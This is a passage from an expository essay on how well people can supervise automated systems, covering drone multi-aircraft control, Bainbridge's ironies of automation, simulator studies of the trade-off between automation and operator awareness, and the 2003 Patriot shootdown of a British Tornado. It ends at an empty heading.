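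The formula is more useful for explaining this problem than for setting staffing levels. It assumes that aircraft need help at regular intervals, one after another. In the first row the operator is always busy, since seven interventions of 30 seconds fill the cycle of 210 seconds. If two aircraft need help at once, one must wait, and the estimate is too high. The formula also counts all waiting as operator time, which makes sense when the operator is working out what has happened, but less so when an aircraft is in a queue. Neglect time also varies with what an aircraft is doing. A Reaper can cruise for a long time without attention, but its crew cannot leave it alone while preparing to fire a missile.

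### What happened when people tried it

In an experiment for Boeing, Mitchell and colleagues tested how operators divide their attention. In a simulator, one operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The researchers varied how often plans changed and how much the computer helped. At one level of assistance, the computer predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested ways to prevent this. At the highest level, it acted by itself unless the operator objected.

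The highest level of automation gave the best results on several measures, but aircraft also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Operators performed worst when they were given predictions of overload, which the researchers had expected to help. Operators who saw the whole schedule on a display tried to perfect it for all four aircraft instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed.

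Most of the waiting came from the operators' loss of situational awareness. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the number of vehicles one person can supervise has a clear upper limit, because people must keep up with events and this kind of waiting is hard to eliminate. The finding supports the last row of the worked example, although the experiment did not test whether longer neglect times increased the waiting. It only partly supports the prediction that supervisors become less aware as automation increases, because the experiment did not compare the operators with people who each had a single aircraft.

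A broader comparison comes from *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, the 2007 study that described the three control loops. Cummings and her co-authors collected the largest number of vehicles that one operator controlled effectively in each of several simulator studies. In every case a computer or someone else kept the vehicles stable. The studies differed in who handled navigation and who made decisions about the mission:

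| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, no further aids | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Computer, with approval | Operator | 2 |
| Small drones with automatic alerts | Operator | Computer, with approval | 2 |
| Up to four drones | Computer, with approval or a veto | Computer, with approval | 4 |
| Armed drones | Computer, with approval | Computer, with approval | 4 |
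| Armed drones attacking air defences | Computer, with approval | Computer offers options, or acts with approval | 5 |
| Loitering weapons that search for targets | Computer alone | Computer, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Computer, with a veto | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Computer alone | Computer, with approval | 12 |

The numbers rise with automation, as the formula predicts, but the tasks also change. The three highest results come from vehicles that need little from the operator. Cruise missiles and loitering weapons do not return, and they have little time or fuel for a change of plan. Air traffic controllers can handle many aircraft partly because each has a pilot on board. A Predator is much more demanding, because it watches a house for hours and may have to follow someone who leaves. The results for armed drones, at four or five, are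 a better guide to what the Air Force had in mind.

Cummings and colleagues were cautious about their comparison. They had assigned levels of automation afterwards to studies designed to answer other questions, and in most of those studies an expert observer had judged whether performance was acceptable. In all but the air traffic study, each operator controlled only one type of vehicle. To measure performance without relying on an observer, the team modeled a mission with armed drones and scored it by fuel use, missed targets and delays. Performance was best with two to four aircraft and became much worse beyond about five. The Air Force's figure of four was therefore at the top of the best range for a system that worked well.

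The studies have conflicting results on whether an operator should approve each action or only have a veto. In one series of experiments with up to four drones, operators who had to approve actions performed better, understood the situation better and trusted the system more. In Mitchell's experiment, operators with only a veto performed best on several measures but killed more friendly targets. Requiring approval did not guarantee careful checking. In a study of armed drones, operators became so used to correct proposals that they accepted wrong ones, which shifted control toward the automation without any change to the rules. They also attacked more things that were not targets as automation increased.

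These results also bear on Singer's statement that performance falls by half on average when an operator moves from one aircraft to two. The origin of the figure is unclear, and it cannot be a general law, because the loss depends on the task, the automation and the measure of performance. The small-drone study in the table makes the most similar comparison. Without further aids, an operator could handle only one aircraft, but either an autopilot or automatic alerts made two possible. The researchers still doubted that one person could fully control several aircraft if the automation was unreliable.

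Singer also quotes a pessimistic NATO judgment about one person controlling several vehicles. It may come from a seven-country task group on this problem, whose aims and main issues Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) present in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*. Their example is a ninefold change, from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three, which they thought would require intelligent assistance. They warned that remote supervisors may see the world through a "keyhole", lose their data link and forget skills they no longer practise. An abnormal situation would then overload them.

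Draper and colleagues thought that remote crews could sometimes know at least as much as a pilot on board, because a crew on the ground may have access to more sources of information, provided that good displays combine them. Their proposed answer to the problems of automation included more automation, in the form of an "artificial cognitive unit" that would share the work of supervision with the operator. The division of tasks would change with the situation. The group described this as a partnership that would not displace the operator, but it would extend the machine's responsibilities into supervision, the job that earlier automation had left to people.

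### The autonomy paradox

Armed Forces Journal's *The autonomy paradox* (2011) argues that systems meant to reduce the need for operators require more people to support them. Its main example is uncrewed aircraft, which need several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground.

The Air Force's staffing estimate shows that multi-aircraft control could do little about this. Pilots made up about 11 per cent of the nearly 15,000 people. If every pilot controlled four aircraft at all times, which nobody proposed, the Air Force would need about 410 pilots instead of 1,650, a saving of around 8 per cent of the total staff. Analysts and maintainers made up almost three quarters of the staff, and the Air Force would need just as many of them if each pilot controlled more aircraft. If it used the spare pilots to fly more patrols, it would need more analysts and maintainers.

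The U.S. Air Force added a mission intelligence coordinator to Predator and Reaper crews because the crews had more and more information to combine. It expected to need about 900 coordinators. The aircraft could stay up for most of a day and send back constant video, and someone had to compare that video with reports from elsewhere, which an autopilot could not do.

The staffing figures nevertheless do not show that autonomy itself created the work on the ground, so the word "paradox" overstates the evidence. The number of patrols rose enormously, and crewed aircraft filming the same places around the clock would also need maintainers and analysts. Autonomy is especially hard to blame because the Predator and Reaper of 2009 still depended heavily on their pilots.

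Armed Forces Journal makes a better argument about coordination. It cites computer scientist Robin Murphy's law, drawn from search-and-rescue robots, that any robot will fall short of its intended autonomy and leave people without good ways to work with it. A machine with little autonomy needs a full-time caretaker. People may trust a more autonomous machine beyond its competence. Highly autonomous systems become opaque, and operators often ask what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The magazine concludes that engineers should design systems in which people and machines depend on each other and control can pass from either one to the other, a form of adjustable autonomy.

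### Multi-aircraft control from 2009 to 2014

By May 2009, according to the U.S. Air Force plan, crews had already flown thousands of combat hours using multi-aircraft control, and the improved ground stations would use the lessons. But this was an exception, since the plan also states that operations at the time restricted each operator to one aircraft. The Air Force wanted to upgrade only the last seven to ten ground stations in production, if it got the money.

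The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced the Flight Plan in February 2014. By then the remotely piloted fleet had flown more than two million combat hours, and the Air Force was preparing to support 65 Predator and Reaper patrols. The new plan kept the main ideas of the old one, including multi-aircraft control, swarms and "loyal wingman" drones that would accompany crewed aircraft. It still presented control of several aircraft in transit as something a new workstation would make possible. Crews were still spending hours on each aircraft's flight to and from its target area.

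The 2014 plan was also more precise about when one crew could control several aircraft. In the near term, it allowed this only with a high level of autonomy, in airspace without serious threats, and without the use of weapons. The targets had to be immobile, and the crew could not gather information about people or activities connected with them. For example, a crew could check several bridges for damage but could not follow a lorry that crossed one of them or watch who got out.

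These conditions ruled out much of what Predators and Reapers did. They also make sense in terms of fan-out, because a crew can leave an aircraft alone for longer when its target is fixed, while a moving person or a possible strike can need attention at any moment and for an unpredictable time. The 2009 plan had also limited multi-aircraft control to benign operations, so the conditions did not return functions to people. They show that the planners had defined a small set of operations in which multi-aircraft control was safe, and that success in those operations had not yet led them to extend it to combat.

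Money was one of several other obstacles that appear in the two plans. The U.S. Air Force had made many of its 2009 projects conditional on funding, and by 2014 it faced budget cuts and the loss of wartime supplements. In 2013 it ended Foxhunt, a research programme on teams of small drones launched from a larger aircraft, to pursue other objectives.

Automatic landing was also late. The 2009 schedule called for a Reaper demonstration in 2010 and a limited version in service in 2011, but the Air Force did not complete its first automatic Reaper landing until 2018. The planners had already blamed earlier delays partly on the manufacturer's limited capacity to develop the technology. They also complained that proprietary designs made it hard to add autonomy to existing systems, because other companies could not easily supply improved parts.

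The aircraft in service were not autonomous enough for the more advanced forms of cooperation, for which the U.S. Air Force wanted each aircraft to diagnose its own faults, avoid other traffic and carry out the right checklist if it lost contact with its pilot. The 2014 plan also names governance as an obstacle to using these methods efficiently across all missions. Habit may have contributed too. In 2007, Cummings and colleagues wrote that some organisations still insisted that a person "fly" each drone, and they described this as more of a cultural problem than a technological one. That explains some resistance to giving up the joystick, but not the ban on moving targets, which the limits of human attention explain better.

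The Air Force remained interested in autonomy even though multi-aircraft control advanced slowly. Its 2014 plan put the first emphasis on having onboard computers process sensor data, so that less of it had to travel over the data link and analysts could concentrate on the important parts. The 2009 plan had already asked laboratories to work on automating analysis. Automating this work could save more labour than automating piloting, because by the 2009 estimate more than three people processed and distributed information for every pilot.

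## What simulator experiments show about operators who supervise automation

A pilot supervising a Reaper as it lands itself, or four drones flying to a target area, must notice when the computer goes wrong and take over in time. Plans for more autonomy depend on people being able to do this. Psychologists have tested this ability mostly in simulators, where they can make the automation fail on purpose and compare operators who had different amounts of automation. The results also bear on the prediction that a supervisor's awareness declines as automation increases.

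### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument that people will struggle to supervise automation is in the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which concerns industrial plants more than aircraft. Bainbridge pointed out that a designer who distrusts the operator automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever is too hard to automate. That includes rare emergencies, which the operator has to handle without the practice that easy, routine work used to provide.

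In studies that Bainbridge cites, experienced operators could bring a process to a new level, such as a new vessel temperature, smoothly and with very few actions. Inexperienced operators overshot, corrected and overshot again. Without practice, people get worse at judging the timing and size of their corrections, so an expert who has only monitored for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. It then becomes hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or a clumsy correction. Predator pilots got into similar oscillations near the runway, although poor camera pictures also contributed.

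Taking over also requires up-to-date knowledge. Operators who ran a plant by hand often came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must suddenly take control has no such time, and usually needs more skill than normal because something has gone wrong.

Monitoring is also difficult because engineers install a computer to decide faster than a person and take more into account. The operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule them. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". That is too strong for some cases, because recognising a bad result can be easier than making a good decision. For example, a pilot who could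 not calculate the best route through a mountain range can still see that the aircraft is about to hit a mountain.

She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a small step toward autonomy could look safe for years because its first supervisors could still do the job themselves. Going back to manual control would be much harder once their successors took over, so the step could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

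Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research and reported no experiment of her own, but the argument has stayed influential. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends it from automation to training, procedures and design, which specialists often use to reduce variation in how people work. According to the essay, few of these measures would work unless people varied what they do to suit the circumstances.

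### Why supervisors fall out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem has several causes, which develop at different speeds and call for different remedies.

One cause is that people process information less actively when they are not making the decisions. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a role in which the operator watches what a computer does and accepts or rejects each action. To do this well, the operator needs to understand the situation about as well as someone in control. But people build that understanding largely by planning and choosing, which the computer now does. The effect can appear within minutes, even in an operator who is alert and trying hard.

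Bainbridge concluded from experiments going back to 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator write down the readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Boredom can also lead people to take control back. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the night shift, against management's wishes, switched the process to manual when no managers were present.

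Alarms are the usual remedy for lapses of vigilance, but somebody then has to notice if an alarm fails. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit after the crew had not set the wing flaps and slats correctly, killing everyone on board except one person. Kaber and Endsley attribute the accident partly to the crew's reliance on an automatic warning of this mistake, which did not work.

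Complacency means relying too much on a system because it has worked well. It overlaps with automation bias, which can lead people to miss a problem because the computer has not pointed it out, as at Detroit, or to follow wrong advice. A good safety record makes both errors more likely. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found much evidence that airline crews were becoming dependent on automation, and concluded that its high reliability made monitoring harder. Some reduction in checking is reasonable, however, because an operator who checked a nearly perfect system as often as a poor one would waste attention that other tasks need.

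Automation can also hide a problem from an operator who is paying attention. If an engine on one side slowly loses power, an autopilot can correct more and more strongly, so the crew sees a steady aircraft until the autopilot reaches its limit. Something like this happened in the 1980s to a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, and the aircraft fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor for unusual changes that they are correcting.

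Skill decay is probably the slowest of these processes, and researchers know less about it. The CAA found little research on whether crews of highly automated aircraft lose the ability to fly by hand. Its evidence was mostly anecdotal, although it found incidents in which crews misjudged an automation failure and responded wrongly.

### Measuring awareness

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested whether a loss of awareness explains why people take over badly from automation. Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice or make a choice. Some participants kept more control over these decisions than others. The experimenters then made the expert system fail and measured how long participants took to decide without it.

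Operators with low awareness were slower to decide after the failure. In general, participants who had left more to the expert system knew less about the situation and recovered less well, while those at intermediate levels of automation stayed more aware. The extra automation did not consistently reduce reported workload. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from active to passive processing. They inferred this from the pattern of results, but it is plausible because lapses of vigilance and loss of skill would have taken longer to develop.

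Awareness is difficult to measure because people do not always know what they have missed. A common method is to freeze the simulation at a random moment, blank the screens and ask questions about the situation. The operator of a drone flying to a bridge might have to say how much fuel is left, whether it is enough to get home, and where the aircraft will be in five minutes. These questions cover all three levels of awareness. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

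The method tests what people knew at the time, before they could work it out with hindsight. However, it interrupts the task, and an operator who cannot remember the fuel level but knows exactly where to look for it gets no credit. The result also depends on which questions the experimenter chooses.

Kaber and Endsley used this technique in a test of ten levels of automation. Thirty university students played a game in which coloured boxes moved toward the centre of a screen, and they had to eliminate as many as possible before the boxes arrived. There were too many boxes to deal with them all, so the players needed a strategy. The researchers divided the work into monitoring the screen, generating possible strategies, selecting one, and implementing it. Half of the ten levels are enough to show the range:

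| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Each student played four ten-minute rounds. In two of them, the automation switched off three times, for a minute each time, and the student had to continue by hand. The other two rounds each froze three times for questions about the game.

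While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. They did worse when they and the computer both generated strategies. But fewer boxes reached the centre unnoticed as automation increased, and the number was highest under manual control. Even in a simple game, the best level of automation therefore depended on the measure of success. The results suggest that handing over execution harms an operator's performance less than handing over planning. Aviation has automated flight in roughly that order, with execution before planning.

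### The trade-off between routine work and recovery

A 2014 meta-analysis led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 experiments of this kind. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later summarised its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but it lowers operators' awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because "the higher the trees are, the harder they fall". For instance, a surgeon guided by a computer might operate faster and more accurately, but might do worse when it fails than a surgeon who had used a simpler aid.

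The experiments used very different tasks, so the group could not average their results directly. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, ranked them again by the measured result, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell every time, and 0 means there was no consistent relationship.

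| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These numbers measure how consistent the effects were, not how large they were, so an average of −0.34 does not mean that operators were a third worse at recovering. The averages for workload and awareness were also weak, and close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Awareness fell with automation in five of the 11 experiments, showed no consistent change in four, and rose in two.

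The trade-off looked much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. On the flight to the bridge, this would be the change from software that marks every vehicle to software that decides which one to follow. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with routine performance was +0.68 and the correlation with recovery was −0.90. Choosing an action may require people to understand the situation in a way that reading an analysis does not. The second figure deserves little weight, though, because the results for the individual experiments imply that only two of them both included this change and measured recovery.

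The group found no level of automation below which the benefits came without added risk. Each increase seemed to bring some further risk, so a designer cannot expect to avoid the problem just by choosing a middle level.

### Experiments with military staff and pilots

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning noted in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments included participants who weren't students, and that these four gave little support to the trade-off. Two of the four involved drones.

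In one of the drone experiments, Calhoun, Draper and Ruff (2009) had six Air Force personnel, none of them experts at the task, reroute drones with different levels of automation. More automation made their routine performance worse, contrary to the usual pattern, and had no measurable effect on workload or awareness. With so few participants, the experiment could have detected only large and consistent effects. Participants tended to respond more slowly at higher levels when the automation was unreliable, as the trade-off predicts, but chance alone would produce such a difference about one time in six.

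In the other drone experiment (Cummings and Mitchell, 2007), active-duty military personnel supervised several drones in an imagined future mission, with only three people at each level of automation. The meta-analysis recorded no effect on performance or awareness, but performance tended to be worse when the computer acted unless the operator objected, especially if plans changed often. A difference like this would occur by chance about one time in 14, which is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in 20.

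One of the remaining two experiments tested air traffic controllers and found no consistent effect of automation on any measure. The other tested airline pilots, who did better with more automation in routine conditions. Both drone experiments were too small to settle whether the trade-off applies to drone crews. One detected no harm from automation among six people, and the other found only a trend toward harm among a dozen.

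*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports clearer differences between three conditions, tested with 12 professional pilots. In the manual condition, the pilots did everything themselves. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer made that decision too. Tracking, a measure of how accurately the pilots controlled the simulated task, was worst in the manual condition. The pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation.

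This result gives a practical reason, apart from any moral or legal one, to keep the pilot in the loop for weapon release. A pilot who still has to make the decision appears to stay more alert to other things. But the computer had already identified the target for the pilot, and faster monitoring does not show that the pilot would have noticed a wrong identification.

### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

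Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the trade-off on eight licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The crews used a computer system that helped them follow procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief valves. Each crew worked by hand and with three levels of automation. During the scenarios, a valve failed to close and the crews had to deal with it.

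More automation did not make the operators worse at handling the fault, nor did it reduce their workload. Their awareness rose with automation, although the trade-off predicts that it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections to the experiment. It did not test how people cope when automation fails, because the fault was in a valve and not in the computer system that helped the crews. The researchers measured awareness by asking which readings were important, but a crew can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews said they felt more out of the loop at higher levels of automation. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a real difference in how they handled the fault. Finally, the experiment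 did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off.

The objection about awareness is the most damaging, because the rise in awareness was the only positive finding that contradicted the trade-off. A drone pilot who knows that fuel is important may still not know that the tank is nearly empty. The small number of crews is also a serious limitation. Each crew also met several similar valve faults and may have expected the later ones after seeing the first.

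The objection about the type of failure is a less convincing reason to set the experiment aside. An experiment that covered only sudden breakdowns of the automation would miss much of what supervisors have to handle. Drone crews also need to deal with engine faults while the autopilot is working perfectly, and automation might help them do so. When a Global Hawk ran off a taxiway at 155 knots, its computer was following the mission plan exactly.

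In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning replied to each point and still warned designers that there was little evidence for the trade-off in complex work. Other nuclear research suggests there is a trade-off. Qing Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had less mental work, but their awareness fell.

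The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues accept that their meta-analysis included few professionals doing realistic work, and that it is unclear how far its results apply to such work. Accidents like those over the Pacific and at Detroit prove that professional crews can lose track of what automation is doing, but not how often crews take over successfully. The evidence is strong enough to reject a plan that assumes a supervisor will always be ready, but too weak to estimate from it how much worse a trained drone crew would perform after each increase in automation.

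Researchers have begun to study more complicated failures. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, describes plans for a simulator in which automatic systems work against each other or operate beyond their limits without detecting that they are doing so. The experiments are meant to test how operators cope and what might help them.

### What students and short sessions cannot show

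Using students can be reasonable, because some features of attention and memory are likely to be similar in everyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. But students have only just learned the task, so their performance after a failure cannot show what happens to an expert who has spent five years monitoring. Students may do badly because they never developed much manual skill, rather than because they lost it.

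A ten-minute round is also too short to test the limit on vigilance that people reach after about half an hour, let alone the effect of an eight-hour night shift. Experiments of this length can show the effects of passive processing and of a confusing display, but they reveal little about boredom or loss of skill, so they may underestimate the harm that automation does over a career.

Frequent failures may also make supervisors look better in the laboratory than they are. In Kaber and Endsley's game, the automation switched off three times in ten minutes, so the students soon knew it would happen again. People are often poor at detecting a system's first failure and better at detecting later ones. A drone pilot might go months without a failure, and would probably be less prepared than a student who had just seen two.

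Other differences between experiments and real operations could make operators look worse than they are. Experimenters usually schedule failures at random, whereas real automation tends to fail in particular conditions, such as icing or a weak data link. Experienced operators learn to recognise these conditions and watch more closely. Most experiments also put one person in front of a screen, but a Reaper has a crew whose members can check on one another. Researchers cannot assume that the errors in both directions cancel out.

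### Awareness of the mission and of the aircraft

Even a reliable drop in awareness could be interpreted in more than one way. Some experiments suggest that automation shifts attention from the aircraft to the mission, in which case Visser and Cummings could both be right about it.

When operators have only one task, automation has sometimes increased their awareness, probably because they have more time to take in information. A second task tends to remove this gain. Over time, operators attend more to the second task and learn less about the automated one. Drone crews always have a second task, since the purpose of the flight is to watch or attack something. Automating the flying would therefore probably help a crew follow a lorry but make the crew less aware of the aircraft's fuel, speed and autopilot settings.

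An average score can hide such a change. Suppose an experimenter freezes a simulation and asks the crew ten questions about the mission and five about the aircraft. A crew flying by hand might get five right about the mission and all five about the aircraft. With the autopilot on, it might get eight right about the mission and only two about the aircraft. The total is ten out of 15 both times, although the crew has lost most of what it would need to take over the flying. Reporting the two scores separately would make the experiment much more useful for judging an increase in autonomy.

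Research on cars suggests that the direction of attention may vary as well. Vasta and Biondi's (2025) meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, began from mixed results. Some earlier studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often while the automation was on. Workload was sometimes unsuitable for the task and sometimes about the same as in manual driving. But drivers who look away may be turning to a phone, while a drone crew's second task is often more important than supervising the aircraft. Commanders might accept a crew that knows less about the aircraft if it knows more about the people below, but they would still need a plan for when the pilot has to intervene.

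### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to leave the operator a real choice. In the 2014 meta-analysis, people recovered better if they still had some part in selecting actions, and the 12 pilots monitored better when they controlled weapon release. Both results, and the trend in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, favour requiring the operator's approval over giving the operator only a veto. But the earlier drone experiments gave conflicting results on this, and an operator who approves proposals out of habit is processing information passively.

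Designers could also have the automation ask for approval less often, but at moments that matter. *Automation Inflicted Differences on Operator Performance in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms* recommends "control gates", at which an automatic procedure stops until the operator confirms that it is going as expected. A drone might have one gate before it leaves its planned route and another before it starts to land. Gates could keep the operator informed without constant requests, if the screen shows what has happened since the last gate. They don't help with events that leave no time to stop.

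Keeping the operator involved also takes attention. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. The conflict is sharper in multi-aircraft control, where active involvement with each aircraft keeps the pilot aware of it but reduces the number of aircraft the pilot can handle. A programme that automates to save staff will therefore be under pressure to remove the work that keeps its supervisors ready.

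Adaptive automation is meant to avoid a fixed compromise by having the computer take over a task when the operator becomes busy and return it when the workload falls. In principle, this protects operators from overload, and the periods of manual control help them maintain skill and attention. But it also adds handovers, which caused accidents on nearly every type of early drone. A pilot who gets a task back after ten minutes has to find out what the computer has been doing before continuing, so the display has to make this easy. Bainbridge suggested a simpler version, in which operators would control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. She expected some readers to find this laughable and recommended that they provide a simulator instead.

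Displays can explain what the automation is doing and why. According to NASA, a more transparent system supports awareness and can reduce the extra harm that failures do under high automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no clear difference between types of display, but it had too few experiments to rule out an effect. More information is not always better, as the overload predictions in the Boeing experiment showed. Bainbridge doubted that people would keep watching any display of a system that almost never failed. She argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if a faster or better method exists.

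Some failures leave too little time for any of this. If a plant can be shut down safely and cheaply, the computer can do so and people can investigate afterwards, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. She thought that engineers should not build the system if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. In such cases, designers have good reason to add automation because the supervisor cannot take over in time, but the addition also gives the supervisor another system to monitor.

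When people have time to act, they need training for situations they rarely meet. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people specifically for their first automation failure, so they cannot show how much such training would help. Simulators can provide practice with known failures, but not with faults that nobody has thought of. Bainbridge therefore wanted operators to learn general problem-solving strategies, and considered it inadequate to rely on written procedures for unfamiliar events. She also thought that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need a person, might require the most investment in training. The Pentagon's 2013 roadmap, by contrast, listed less training among the advantages of automatic landing.

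## Patriot in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988: air defence crews and their computers

Air defence crews have supervised automation in combat, where firing at the wrong target or failing to fire at a real threat can kill people. Their work was automated early because an incoming missile may leave only seconds to identify it, decide and fire. Patriot, a US Army system, fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. In 2003 it destroyed two friendly jets during the invasion of Iraq. Aegis does a similar job on US Navy ships. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Singer presents both cases as examples of people deferring to a computer, but the investigations support him far better on Patriot than on the Vincennes.

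### What the crew must do in each mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and other air defence systems. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes two firing modes. If the crew does nothing, Patriot holds its fire in semi-automatic mode and shoots in automatic mode. Singer says Aegis has four modes.

| System and mode | What the crew must do |
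|---|---|
| Patriot, semi-automatic | Authorise each engagement before the system can fire |
| Patriot, automatic | Stop any engagement that looks wrong |
| Aegis, semi-automatic | Judge, with the computer's help, when and at what to fire |
| Aegis, automatic special | Set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and leave the rest to the computer |
| Aegis, automatic | Watch the data while the system works without them |
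| Aegis, casualty | Nothing, while the computer does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit |

People can override Aegis in every mode, and a Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight. But Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley describes as mostly all or nothing, gives an operator few points at which to influence the computer's choices.

### How automatic firing became normal

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled the battle. This made sense for a nuclear war, and there were no friendly jets at that height to hit by mistake. Patriot operates in lower, more crowded airspace, where a wrong identification is much more likely.

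The Army knew about the problem when it began to field Patriot in 1984. Hawley's team had found the automatic mode too "brittle" for use against ordinary aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Official guidance was not to use it, but it stayed in the system because it was already available and might help in some Cold War emergency.

Upgrades from 1988 gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, which move too fast for an operator to approve each step, so crews in the 1991 Gulf War switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. Scientists soon disputed how well Patriot had worked, and there were anecdotal reports that it had nearly fired on friendly aircraft. But the Army was delighted with the system and, according to Hawley, became complacent and started to rely on the automatic mode.

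Singer's argument lacked a case like this, in which an apparent success in one war helped turn a mode that the Army had discouraged into its normal way of operating. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had argued for caution and lost. But he set out his objections in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootdowns, and a technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

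The Army had a reason for the change besides complacency. Ballistic missiles left crews too little time to consent, so the Army would have needed some form of automatic firing even if the 1991 war had gone badly. But the missile threat does not explain why the Army then cut both the training and the experience of the crews who supervised the system.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members.

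The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the British board of inquiry found that they had followed those rules.

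A minute is much longer than the "few seconds" that Singer says Patriot crews have. This crew had time to seek a second opinion, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

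Several other failures had to coincide:

- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. These might not have helped if the Tornado's whole IFF system had lost power, but the board thought that their absence increased the risk.
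- The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, because programmers had based it on weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado fitted it.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had not practised recognising false alarms.

If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

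The evidence for automation bias is strong here because the computer misclassified the Tornado and the crew accepted the classification, as they had been trained to do. Yet the board also concluded that a working encrypted IFF would have prevented both the misclassification and the shot, so the crew would have let the Tornado land without any change to their habits or their computer.

It is less clear how much of the firing decision the crew had left to Patriot. According to the British summary, they launched the missile, but Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which they would only have had to let the launch go ahead. The difference probably mattered little that night, because a crew trained to trust the system, with almost no other information, would probably have approved the shot if the system had required their approval.

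### The F/A-18

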